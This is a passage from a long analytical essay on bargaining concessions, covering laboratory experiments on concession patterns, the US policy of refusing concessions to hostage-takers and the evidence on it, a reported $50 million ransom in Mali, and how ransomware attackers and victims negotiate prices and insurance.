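Equal cuts don't show where the price will stop falling. After three cuts of $100, the obvious guess is that the next price will be $1,100. In the shrinking pattern, each cut is roughly a third of the one before. If that continued, the next two cuts would be about $8 and $3, and all future cuts would total only $12 or $13. A student who extended the pattern would expect the rent to settle a little below $1,190.

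Most people wouldn't work this out, but they can see that the concessions are running out. They lower their own ambitions because pushing further seems more likely to end the talks. Tey and colleagues note that the pattern signals a bottom line whether or not the negotiator has reached one.

Concessions can also shrink too fast. In another experiment, a simulated seller asked $1,500 for a used laptop and made three concessions. The buyers' average final offers depended on the pattern of those concessions.

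| Alex's concessions | Buyers' average final offer |
|---|---|
| All the same size | $909 |
| Shrinking slowly | $957 |
| Shrinking at a moderate pace | $975 |
| One very large, then very small ones | $937 |

Tey and colleagues suggest that after a huge first cut, the original price looks like a fluke and the tiny cuts that follow look manipulative. In a supplementary study, calling the last offer a "bottom line" strengthened the effect.

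The largest difference appeared among executive MBA students negotiating a signing bonus by email. Some recruiters raised a $20,000 offer by $2,000, then $750, then $250, while others raised it to $23,000 in one step. In their final counteroffer, candidates who had seen the shrinking raises asked for $23,650 on average, and the others asked for $28,161. But the recruiters differed in how many raises they made as well as in whether the raises shrank. Candidates might have demanded more after a single $3,000 raise simply because it came so easily. The apartment experiment is a cleaner test, and its effect was much smaller.

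Few negotiators plan shrinking price cuts unprompted. Tey and colleagues asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of price cuts, and 40 percent chose equal cuts while 6 percent chose shrinking ones. If shrinking cuts became common, buyers might stop believing that they show the seller is near the limit, since a seller with plenty of room left can make the same cuts. Buyers can already protect themselves by keeping their original target in mind. In the experiments, those who did so were as ambitious as before.

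### When toughness ends without a deal

Most of the results so far concern offers or the terms of completed deals. A tough bargainer also risks getting no deal, and many studies are poorly designed to detect this. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) points out that experimenters often penalise participants for failing to agree, or strongly imply that they should agree. Researchers may then leave the few negotiations that end without a deal out of the analysis.

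Counting only the talks that end in a deal can make toughness look better than it is. Suppose hard bargainers reach a deal in 7 of 10 talks and gain 60 from each deal, while soft bargainers reach one in 9 of 10 talks and gain 50. If failed talks count as zero, hard bargainers average 42 per talk and soft bargainers average 45.

Mertes and colleagues found only three earlier experiments that compared how often talks failed when bargainers conceded generously and when they conceded little or late. Stinginess led to more failures in two of them and made no clear difference in the third. Each experiment had just 16 to 24 people per condition, and the players could exchange numerical offers but not discuss them.

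Mertes and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which participants had a more realistic conversation with an accomplice, who made concessions in one of several patterns. High demands and small concessions clearly made the talks more likely to fail. Participants who faced this approach became angry and concluded that the other person didn't really want an agreement, and both reactions helped explain the failures.

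A stingy bargainer offers the other side less, and also breaks the social rule that people should return what others give them. Mertes and colleagues varied the patterns of concessions in their experiment to separate these two possible causes of breakdowns. They found that talks broke down because the stingy bargainer offered less value, not because it failed to match the other side's concessions.

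That is encouraging for a seller who makes shrinking concessions, because they can add up to as much as equal ones. But the apartment and laptop experiments measured only the buyers' next offer, so they don't show whether the tactic makes negotiations break down more often.

Many people also dislike walking away, which helps hard bargainers. Mertes and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which even experienced negotiators often chose an agreement that was worse for them than no deal. Such negotiators may concede too much to a tough bargainer, while others walk away from deals that would have benefited both sides.

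### Concessions that wait for a response

In 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to be flexible without being exploited. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and invites the other to respond in kind. It carries out the early steps on schedule, even if the other side hasn't responded, but keeps enough strength to defend itself. It takes larger steps only if the other side reciprocates. Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory research on the elements of this plan in 1978 and found the results broadly favourable to it.

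The claimant from the first section, who demands 60 and would accept 40, could use a similar plan and come down by 4 at a time, taking each further step only after the counterpart gives something of similar value, perhaps on another issue. A counterpart who gives nothing back would then gain only 4, instead of the 20 they would gain if the claimant dropped straight to 40.

This protects the claimant only if the condition is believable. If the counterpart knows that the claimant would rather take 40 than leave with nothing, it can keep the first 4 and wait for the claimant to drop the condition. The copying partner in Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment did not face this problem, because it followed a script and could not back down.

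Casey the landlord made the same shrinking cuts whatever the student offered, so a student could receive all of them without giving anything in return. The cuts protected Casey because students believed they were nearly over and limited their demands. A copying partner, by contrast, can cooperate indefinitely but stops as soon as the other player defects. Osgood's plan combines features of both, because its early steps are small and its later ones depend on the other side's response.

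People respond to how reliably a partner reciprocates. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents play three games of 100 rounds each against a computer that copied their last move with a certain probability. How much they cooperated varied with that probability. A hint about the computer's rule made them cooperate more, even where cooperating wasn't to their advantage. Revealing a conditional rule can therefore help the side that reveals it, although these players may have trusted the hint too much.

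In a doctoral thesis on games between real players, Santa Barbara (1972) found that pairs who reached a high level of cooperation had combined cooperative signals with firmness.

### Students, small stakes and scripts

Two live players often do worse than one player facing a good script. When Keiffer and Deutsch's subjects played each other in the ordinary two-person game, they cooperated in about 12 of 30 rounds, compared with about 22 against a scripted partner that copied their moves. A real bargainer may misread a move, hold a grudge or forget to reward a concession.

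People also respond differently to the same script. O'Grady, in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that women cooperated more with a partner who ignored their moves, while men cooperated more with one who responded to them. Men also cooperated more when they believed the partner was human rather than a machine. Deutsch and colleagues in Europe and the United States ran the same bargaining experiment at eight sites, and the American sites differed from each other as much as sites in different countries did.

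The stakes were usually small, but it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1967) studied the effect of stakes directly in *The Effect of Incentive Magnitude on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Deutsch's 1966 report gives results from this line of work, in which people played 20 rounds for real or imaginary money. They cooperated 9.2 times on average for imaginary dollars and 6.3 times for real ones. Among those playing for real money, cooperation did not differ significantly between payoffs in cents and payoffs in dollars.

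In the experiment at eight sites, however, pairs cooperated more when they bargained for money than when they bargained for points. The two people could agree to divide a sum or each take a smaller private amount. Playing for money may make people greedier in a game that rewards betrayal and more careful in one that rewards agreement.

Boothby and colleagues add that most negotiation research uses simplified exercises between strangers, and that a tactic that works on a stranger may fail with a friend. Strangers in a laboratory also have little reason to worry about their reputations. Even so, they may carry lessons from one partner to the next. Keiffer and Deutsch told their subjects that they would meet a new person every 30 rounds, but earlier partners affected how subjects played with later ones, so strongly that Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first 30 rounds.

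## Refusing concessions to hostage-takers

A government whose citizens have been kidnapped has strong reasons to change its position, and other kidnappers can learn from what it does. In these experiments, by contrast, the bargainers followed a fixed script and the people facing them had little to lose. The United States tries to commit itself in advance through a policy of refusing all concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. Researchers disagree about whether this policy protects Americans from kidnapping, but there is stronger evidence that it endangers those already held captive.

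### How the American policy began

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the policy to one crisis. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan. It demanded the release of prisoners in Israel and Germany, and of Sirhan Sirhan, who had shot Senator Robert F. Kennedy in 1968. The United States was willing to talk and sent a senior diplomat. But when a reporter asked about Sirhan, President Nixon said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so." Hours after hearing this, the kidnappers murdered both Americans and a Belgian official.

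An answer to one question about one prisoner then became general policy. Jenkins has studied hostage cases for the research organisation RAND since the early 1970s and has helped negotiate private ransoms. He found no sign that officials had compared the policy with alternatives.

Before Khartoum, the United States had often wanted other governments to give in. American officials held that a host country had a duty to protect foreign diplomats and should do whatever would bring them home. When guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador to Brazil in September 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for him. Over the next 15 months, it freed 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. In 1970, Uruguay refused to free 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser. American officials considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information,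 but Mitrione's captors killed him first.

The early aim was therefore to stop host governments from passing the problem to Washington. Deterrence later became the main justification, along with the arguments that ransoms pay for weapons and that freeing prisoners undermines the courts.

The policy has only ever bound the American government. Officials discourage families and companies from paying ransoms but don't stop them, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. In 1985, hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the talks, which it called a coincidence, and 700 more after the last hostages came home. The United States could say it had conceded almost nothing, but a kidnapper might still have concluded that seizing Americans works.

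### What refusal needs in order to deter

The deterrence argument for refusing concessions is that kidnappers who expect to gain nothing will stop taking hostages. This requires that they know about the policy, believe it, and want only what it denies them.

Most kidnappers of Americans probably know about the policy of refusing concessions. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who may never have heard of the policy, carried out only 18 of them.

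But many kidnappers want something else. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118 of the kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind whether a government or a family paid it. Political groups may want things they can get without any concession, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or a reason to kill a hostage and blame the government for refusing to negotiate.

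Terrorists may not believe a government's pledge to refuse concessions, even when the government means it. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate. As Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which affects how often hostage missions fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, based on their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions in return.

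Suppose that half of all missions fail, and that a failed mission has a payoff of −10 for the group. If the mission succeeds, the group gets 30 if the government concedes and 0 if it refuses. Let p be the probability that the government concedes once the group has hostages. The group's expected payoff from attacking is half of 30p minus half of 10, or 15p − 5, so it attacks only if p is greater than 1/3.

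The government may intend to refuse every time, but it doesn't know in advance who the hostages will be. It might hold out for most captives but give way for a busload of children. If half of all successful missions produced hostages for whom it would give way, the probability p of a concession would be 0.5 whatever the government had declared, and the group would attack. The group could also deliberately choose such hostages. Sandler and Arce note that Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974, despite its no-negotiation policy.

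Economists call such a pledge time inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce beforehand but not the best one to follow once hostages are taken. A declaration alone does not bind the government. Sandler and Arce suggest that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a severe penalty for conceding. Either would work like the enforceable bet made by Schelling's house buyer. Lapan and Sandler also considered whether concern for its reputation could make a government keep its word.

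A pledge to refuse concessions can fail to deter attacks even if everybody believes it. Suppose the publicity from a refusal is worth 12 to the group. If half of missions still fail, the group expects to gain 1 + 9p from an attack, which is positive even if the government never concedes (p = 0). If better protection cut the success rate to 40 percent, a group that was certain of refusal would lose 1.2 on average and have no reason to attack.

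The best-known breach of the American policy came in 1985 and 1986, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting it to use its influence over groups in Lebanon that were holding Americans. Three hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen, were released. But the kidnappers seized other people as they let these go, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages to trade. The American public did not learn of the deal until late 1986, but the people best placed to repeat it already knew, and other kidnappers learned of it once it was exposed.

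Secret concessions can also make refusal look more successful than it was. In 1971, Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador and let him go after eight months, although Uruguay had freed no prisoners in exchange. Officials saw this as a victory for refusing concessions, and Jenkins writes that Britain has kept to the policy ever since. In 2002, a British newspaper reported that the guerrillas had secretly received £42,000.

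People can also suspect a ransom when nobody paid one, because a government that refuses to pay can't easily prove it. When al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after talks with Qatar, everyone involved denied that anyone had paid, but many people suspected a ransom anyway.

### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, provide the main statistical evidence for refusing concessions. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom; the rest of the European Union; and what they called the "Concessionaires", which were Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of those ten are in the EU group, so similar results for the two groups are not independent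 confirmation.

Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won a concession for hostages from each group.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for Americans more often than for citizens of the Concessionaires, though the American figure may include the arms sales to Iran and concessions by other governments. After 2001, as expected, they won concessions less often for Americans, but they still won something in about one American case in nine, compared with about one in four for citizens of the Concessionaires.

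Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model treats kidnappings as random events that occur at an average rate. If the average is two a month, some months will have none and others will have four or five. A changepoint is a date when the underlying rate shifts. The Bayesian model estimates how probable different dates and sizes of shift are, which helps distinguish a lasting rise from a run of bad months. They then examined how much kidnappers' past successes in negotiations had raised the rate.

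They estimate that these successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013. At the 2001–2013 estimates, an average of two kidnappings a month would rise to between 3.3 and 3.7. The rate rose by 80 percent for the EU group after 2006 and by 72 percent for the Concessionaires after 2008.

Brandt and colleagues think the United States and the United Kingdom avoided the 87 percent increase by conceding less. The figure depends on the model's prediction of what would have happened under another policy, which nobody can check by counting kidnappings. Americans were still the most frequent victims, with 84 taken since 2001. In a university news release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler says that Americans will be the main target whatever their government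 does, but that concessions would make things worse. He calls getting a hostage back by giving in "trading one for one", because kidnappers will take roughly one more person as a result.

Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, came to a similar conclusion by comparing the countries where attacks happened. They studied 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries and autonomous regions between 1978 and 2005. About a third led to negotiations, and in about half of those the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted. For each country and year, they calculated an index, the logarithm of one plus the total number of incidents, deaths and hostages. This index rose with the share of incidents that led to negotiations.

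Arin and colleagues also concluded that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones. They compared elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the index when the rate of negotiation or success rises by 1 percent. The elasticity was 0.72 for negotiating and 0.37 for negotiations in which the terrorists gained something. But this difference arises mostly because negotiations were twice as common as successes, so a 1 percent increase in negotiations is a larger change. Going from never negotiating to always negotiating raised the index by 0.98, nearly the same as the 1.04 increase from no successes to all successes.

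When Arin and colleagues put both rates into one analysis, only the negotiation rate had a clear effect, which is a better reason to worry about failed talks. Kidnappers may see a willingness to talk as a sign that they could win something next time. But in monthly data for single countries, the index rose after more negotiation in Iraq and Lebanon and fell in Colombia, so individual conflicts may differ greatly from the average.

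### Who is taken and who comes home

The United States and Britain have the clearest no-concessions policies, so if kidnappers preferred victims whose governments pay, they should take fewer Americans and Britons. Jenkins found no such pattern. Between 1970 and 2016, the database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans, 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans.

*Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015) looked for signs that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality, using 1,485 records of Westerners kidnapped abroad since 2001. For most of the worst-affected countries, kidnappings of their citizens rose and fell with the general trend. Kidnappings of French citizens showed no distinct increase, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms. Loertscher and Milton think many victims were taken because they happened to be within reach.

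Nationality mattered much more after capture. Jihadist groups executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries. In March 2013, kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers travelling together, David Haines and Federico Motka, and held them in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, came home in May 2014. Four months later, Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British.

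New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses the think tank's own database of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, including those seized by pirates. The table combines the paper's counts with Loertscher and Milton's release rates for hostages of jihadist groups.

| Nationality | Hostages taken, 2001–2016 (New America) | Released by jihadists, 2001–2015 (Loertscher and Milton) |
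|---|---|---|
| United States | 225 | 16% |
| Italy | 148 | 81% |
| France | 143 | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 137 | 24% |

New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 25 percent of Americans and 33 percent of Britons. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four of its American hostages there died.

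Policy explains only part of the gap. Jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain, and killing their citizens served as revenge and propaganda. Loertscher and Milton also found that 73 percent of executions came within 30 days of capture, while most Western hostages spent three to six months in captivity. Some of the killers may never have wanted a ransom. But France had a similar reputation among jihadists, and its citizens came home far more often.

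A change of policy within one country would be better evidence than a comparison between countries. After a failed rescue in Niger in 2010, President Nicolas Sarkozy resolved that France would pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that attempt. But at least five of the twelve involved rescue attempts or reprisals for actual or threatened raids, and France still paid some ransoms. We therefore can't tell from these deaths what refusing to pay would have done by itself.

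### Why the studies disagree

Terrorist kidnappings of foreigners are so rare that a few incidents can change the result. Kidnappings of Americans averaged about eight a year over 47 years. In Loertscher and Milton's data, Turkey comes first largely because two incidents produced 77 Turkish hostages, and one incident in Niger added 22 Italians.

Researchers also don't know who paid. Governments deny paying, families keep ransoms quiet, and one government may pay for another's citizen. If a study records a secret ransom as a refusal, it will underestimate the effect of refusing on kidnappings, or make the captors seem more merciful than they were.

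None of the simple comparisons between nationalities properly accounts for how many people of each nationality kidnappers could have taken. There were 225 American hostages and 143 French ones. If 100,000 Americans and 40,000 French citizens worked in dangerous places, kidnappers would have taken 2.3 of every thousand Americans and 3.6 of every thousand French, so the French would have been in more danger even though fewer of them were hostages. These numbers of workers are invented, and the real ones could show that Americans were in more danger.

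Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time, but exposure can change over that time. Jenkins notes that some of the later kidnappings took place in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. If al-Qaeda expanded there for reasons unrelated to ransoms, kidnappings and ransoms would both have risen without either causing the other.

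The studies also address different questions. Jenkins, New America, and Loertscher and Milton mostly ask whether kidnappers pick victims by nationality, while Brandt and colleagues ask whether successful kidnappers go on to kidnap more. A group that takes whichever foreigner it can find might use a French ransom to hire more men and then seize a Canadian, a Briton and another French citizen. The ransom would have caused all three kidnappings, but a comparison of nationalities would not detect that effect. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility.

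Jenkins concludes that there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground". His conclusion seems fair, since a kidnapper can see a ransom being paid and want another, while a refusal is harder to see and believe.

### Weighing more kidnappings against more releases

Even if concessions cause more kidnappings, they might leave fewer people dead or in captivity. Suppose kidnappers seize 100 Americans and the government refuses to make concessions. At New America's release rate for jihadist groups, 25 come home and 75 don't. If concessions led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, kidnappers would seize 164 to 187 people. Fewer than 75 of them would fail to come home if concessions also raised the release rate above 54 percent at the low end of that range, or 60 percent at the high end.

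Hostages from the rest of the EU fare much better, with 81 percent coming home. At that rate, between 31 and 36 Americans would not come home.

The calculation is crude because it combines results from studies with different samples and assumes that jihadists would treat Americans like other hostages if Washington paid ransoms. It also omits the months the additional victims would spend in captivity before their release and, most importantly, everyone the kidnappers attack with the money.

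The argument for refusing therefore depends heavily on what ransoms fund. Jenkins describes a similar change in American policy, which first aimed mainly to stay out of negotiations, then to deter kidnappers, and then to cut off terrorists' funds. New America replies that ransoms for Westerners brought Islamic State little of its income, and that negotiating a payment can help governments trace the kidnappers. Ransoms matter more to groups with fewer other ways to raise money. Jenkins estimates that Uruguay's guerrillas had to rob about 30 banks to collect $1 million, while Argentina's could get as much from one kidnapping.

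### When someone else will pay

Argentina's government took a firm line when guerrillas began kidnapping people in the early 1970s, and the guerrillas turned to companies. In May 1971, they seized corporate executives and demanded that their employer finance projects such as food distribution in poor neighbourhoods, and the company agreed.

The next kidnappers wanted the government to release prisoners and a company to rehire dismissed workers and spend $1 million on shoes and school supplies for poor children. The government refused and sent out search parties, and the hostage died in a rescue attempt. In 1972, another group asked for cash and got it. Demands soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions, and companies began to buy kidnap insurance. When they sent their foreign staff home, the guerrillas seized local employees instead.

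A firm policy can therefore protect the party that adopts it by shifting the danger to others who are more willing to compromise. If researchers had counted only demands on the Argentine government, its policy might have looked like a success. The companies had little reason to consider how each payment would harm the next company.

Argentina banned private ransoms but rarely interfered with them. Italy and Colombia also outlawed payment for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins thinks such laws may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals.

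Sandler and Arce give an example of terrorists changing methods. After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose. Arin and colleagues looked for a similar shift from hostage-taking to bombings and other attacks when governments refused to negotiate, but found no evidence of one. They also did not find that negotiations elsewhere affected hostage-taking in a given country. Their country-level data would not show whether hostage-takers switched from targeting a government to targeting companies in the same country.

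Willingness to pay ransom seems less dangerous where the police catch kidnappers. In the United States, families of ordinary kidnapping victims routinely pay, often with the FBI's help. The FBI used the negotiations to gather information, and the arrest rate came close to 100 percent. Kidnapping for ransom became rare despite the payments because kidnappers could not expect to keep the money.

Jenkins thinks that whether kidnappings continue depends most on what happens to the kidnappers. In Argentina, kidnappings ended only when the military regime destroyed the guerrillas in a campaign of repression that also targeted its other opponents. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and they attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Raids are less of a threat to people willing to die than arrest is to criminals who want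 to spend the ransom.

### The ransom in Mali

In September 2025, al-Qaeda's West African affiliate, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), kidnapped an Emirati prince in Mali. It soon released him, apparently for one of the largest ransoms on record, but accounts of the deal differ.

NDTV's *Royal Ransoms, Kidnappings* reports a ransom of at least $50 million for one Emirati sheikh. The Conclave's *UAE pays $50 million ransom to secure release of two Emirati hostages* reports that the same sum freed two people, after JNIM had demanded $100 million and the release of prisoners. A news report quoted on the blog Law in Action puts the payment at more than $20 million, plus the release of dozens of Islamist extremists from prison in Mali.

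United Nations experts first treated the payment as unconfirmed. In February, the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) mentioned "reports of" a single ransom of around $50 million. By August, the experts described it as money that JNIM had received. The Reuters story *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* (Lewis, 2026) reports that they did not identify the hostage or the payer.

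The Jerusalem Post's version of the story adds that three regional sources named the United Arab Emirates as the payer. They said JNIM freed an Emirati and two other foreigners after the payment. An Emirati official said the country was committed to fighting terrorism and its financing, but did not address the details.

The $50 million figure has the most support, but the accounts that give it may share the same sources. The UN experts rely partly on briefings from intelligence services and did not explain how they traced the money. If JNIM accepted prisoners in place of cash, the total value of the deal might be about the same even at the lower figure.

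Security sources told Reuters that ransoms for foreigners are typically $4 million to $6 million, so a payment of $50 million would be about 8 to 12 times the usual amount. It would equal $6,000 to $7,200 for each of JNIM's 7,000 to 8,000 fighters in the Sahel. The UN experts found that JNIM had shared most of the money among its units in the region, and that some went to al-Qaeda's leadership and its branch in Yemen. They concluded that the money had played "a key role" in financing JNIM's offensive across Mali. In April 2026, JNIM and allied rebels attacked the capital and several other towns, and killed the defence minister.

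The ransom did not start the offensive, however, because JNIM had begun blocking fuel supplies to the capital, Bamako, in September 2025, the month it seized the prince. The ransom also cannot explain most of that year's kidnappings, which happened before anyone could have paid for the prince. JNIM took a record number of foreigners between May and October 2025, and the UN experts put the number seized around Bamako and in southern Mali at more than 20.

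Causation may partly run the other way, since a group that seizes more foreigners is more likely to catch a very valuable one. Earlier, smaller ransoms could still have encouraged the campaign. The UN experts believe payments led JNIM to see kidnapping as a key source of revenue and made foreigners prime targets.

The number of foreigners kidnapped after October 2025 would be a better test of the large payment's effect, but only if compared with the number who stayed. If companies and embassies sent their people home, kidnappings could fall while the risk to each remaining foreigner rose.

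The payment may also affect what kidnappers elsewhere ask for. Groups other than JNIM know the amount only from published reports, most of which put it at $50 million. Even if the true amount was closer to $20 million, the next government to negotiate for a wealthy citizen may face a demand based on the larger figure.

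## Ransomware attackers who know what the victim can pay

Ransomware attackers get into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. While inside the network, they may find the victim's financial records and insurance policy and learn how much it could pay before they name a price. Kidnappers, by contrast, usually have to guess how much a hostage's family or employer can raise.

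Few human bargainers come closer than ransomware victims to facing an opponent who can read their fallback position, as someone might read an AI delegate's instructions. But a company's accounts show only how much it could pay, so the attackers still have to find out how much it is willing to pay.

### Prices based on the victim's revenue

CryptoLocker, a ransomware program from 2013, charged each victim $400 or €400. Later attackers charged richer victims more. Hack and Wu (2021), in *"We wait, because we know you." Inside the ransomware negotiation economics*, examined 681 negotiations with one ransomware group from 2019 and 30 with another from late 2020 and early 2021.

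In the first set, 116 victims paid, at an average of about $401,000. Hack and Wu knew the annual revenue of only 32 of them. Companies with revenue under $100 million typically paid about 1.1 percent of it, and larger companies about 0.2 percent.

Hack and Wu's figures don't establish their conclusion that the attackers knew what victims would pay before the talks began. Three companies that each had revenue of about $7 million paid roughly $67,000, $87,000 and $369,000. Ransoms would also rise with revenue if attackers began with a guess and found each victim's limit by haggling, because richer companies can afford more.

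The chat records are better evidence that attackers look at the victim's finances. One attacker told a Fortune 500 company that its revenue was $16 billion to $18 billion, and that the labour needed to restore its servers would cost about $10 million. The attacker was estimating what the company would lose by not paying, as well as its wealth. The company had said it could pay at most $2.25 million. The attackers asked for $28.75 million and got $14.4 million, less than 0.1 percent of the company's revenue.

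Hack and Wu suspect that people who are good at hacking may not be as good at reading financial statements. A company with large revenue also may not have millions of dollars available to buy cryptocurrency.

### How far the price comes down

Hack and Wu describe several victims who got discounts.

| Opening demand | Ransom paid | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $500,000 | 96% |
| $12 million | $1.5 million | 88% |
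| $1 million | $150,000 | 85% |
| $1 million | $350,000 | 65% |
| $4 million | $1.5 million | 63% |
| $28.75 million | $14.4 million | 50% |
| $2 million | $1.95 million | 3% |

They chose these cases as illustrations, so the table doesn't show what a typical victim saves. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 51 percent of the organisations that paid had negotiated a price below the demand.

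The victim that saved only 3 percent had told the attackers that it wanted the key and asked for a lower price because it had had a difficult year. The victim facing a $12 million demand kept insisting that it couldn't raise the money. It offered $1 million, then $1.2 million, $1.35 million and $1.4 million. Its concessions got smaller each time, as the landlord's did in the rent experiment.

The victim facing a $13 million demand offered $300,000 and slowly raised the offer to $425,000. The attackers called the offers ridiculous, asked for ten times as much and warned that the price would double in 21 hours. The attackers accepted when the victim offered $500,000 and said this was final.

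Attackers can afford to accept very little from any one victim, because they have already paid for the attack and handing over the decryption key costs them almost nothing. They have more reason to refuse a low offer if later victims will hear about the discount. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) found smaller discounts in attacks by groups that rent their software to other criminals, and suggest that these groups keep prices rigid to protect their reputation.

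Attackers who concede little may lose some deals. Meurs and colleagues also studied 237 published negotiations. The group LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of 8 percent and got paid in 7 percent of its cases, while Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22 to 41 percent and got paid in 31 to 35 percent. The groups may have attacked different kinds of victims, however, so the discounts may not account for the whole difference in how often they got paid.

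Victims who wrote more messages got larger discounts and paid more often. Almost half of the victims whose talks ran past 100 messages paid, while none of the 43 whose talks ended within ten messages did. But victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep writing. In Dutch case files, negotiations that lasted longer were less likely to end in payment.

Paying can also invite a further demand. Of 119 victims in the Dutch files who paid, at least nine were then asked for more. One company paid about €10,000, after which the attackers said this was the price for a single server and asked for roughly €1.3 million. The company refused and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. None of the victims who paid suffered another ransomware attack within a year, so the files contain little evidence that paying quickly attracts new attackers.

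### Insured and uninsured victims

Insurance that covers ransoms gives the victim someone else's money to fall back on. In one of the chats Hack and Wu studied, an attacker who knew the victim was insured wrote, "We would never ask for such an amount if you did not have insurance." Another attacker refused to accept less than the insured amount.

In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues looked for the effect of insurance in attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022. They combined Dutch police reports with cases from an incident response company, which helps victims recover.

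| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share who paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average ransom among those who paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |

Insured victims differed from uninsured ones in other ways, so Meurs and colleagues used a hurdle model that controlled for the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the attackers had stolen data, the year, and whether the case came from the police, the company or both. The model estimates separately whether a victim pays and, if it does, how much.

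With these controls, insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those who paid still paid about 2.8 times as much. In the raw averages, they paid 5.3 times as much.

Insurance may not explain all of the remaining difference. Companies that depend heavily on their computers have more to lose in an attack and more reason to buy cover. Meurs and colleagues also suggest that a victim may agree to a higher price because the insurer is paying. That could happen even if the attackers didn't know about the policy, and the data don't record whether they did.

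The 2025 paper by Meurs and colleagues has more direct evidence about the bargaining. Among victims with similar revenue and opening demands, insured ones got smaller discounts. This could be because attackers held out for the insurer's money or because insured victims haggled less.

### Turning a company against its insurer

In February 2023, the security company Varonis described ransom notes in which a group called HardBit asked victims to reveal their insurance limits. According to SC Media's *This ransomware group wants you to double-cross your insurer*, HardBit wanted to know the maximum payout so that it could demand that amount. The notes described the insurer as the victim's enemy. Silicon UK's *Ransomware Hackers Ask Victims For Cyber Insurance Details* quotes HardBit's promise not to demand more than $10 million from a company insured for that amount.

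Suppose such a company has a policy that covers the whole ransom, and could settle for $2 million if the policy's limit stayed secret. Revealing the limit might raise the ransom to $10 million, which would cost the insurer another $8 million. The company, which mostly wants the ordeal to end, would pay nothing extra and might get its files back sooner.

Accepting HardBit's invitation would still be risky for the company. Security Affairs notes that insurance contracts forbid customers from revealing the insured amount to attackers. If the insurer found out and refused to pay, the company would face a $10 million demand alone. Nothing would bind HardBit to its promise not to ask for more, either.

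Kidnap insurers have dealt with this conflict for much longer. The economist Anja Shortland describes their methods in *Kidnap* (2019). The insurers require customers to keep the policy secret, and they reimburse a ransom only after the family or employer has raised and paid it. Specialist negotiators increase their offers slowly, by a smaller amount each time, so that the kidnappers believe the money is running out. The insurers also have reason to care about the next victim, because they may have to pay for that kidnapping too.

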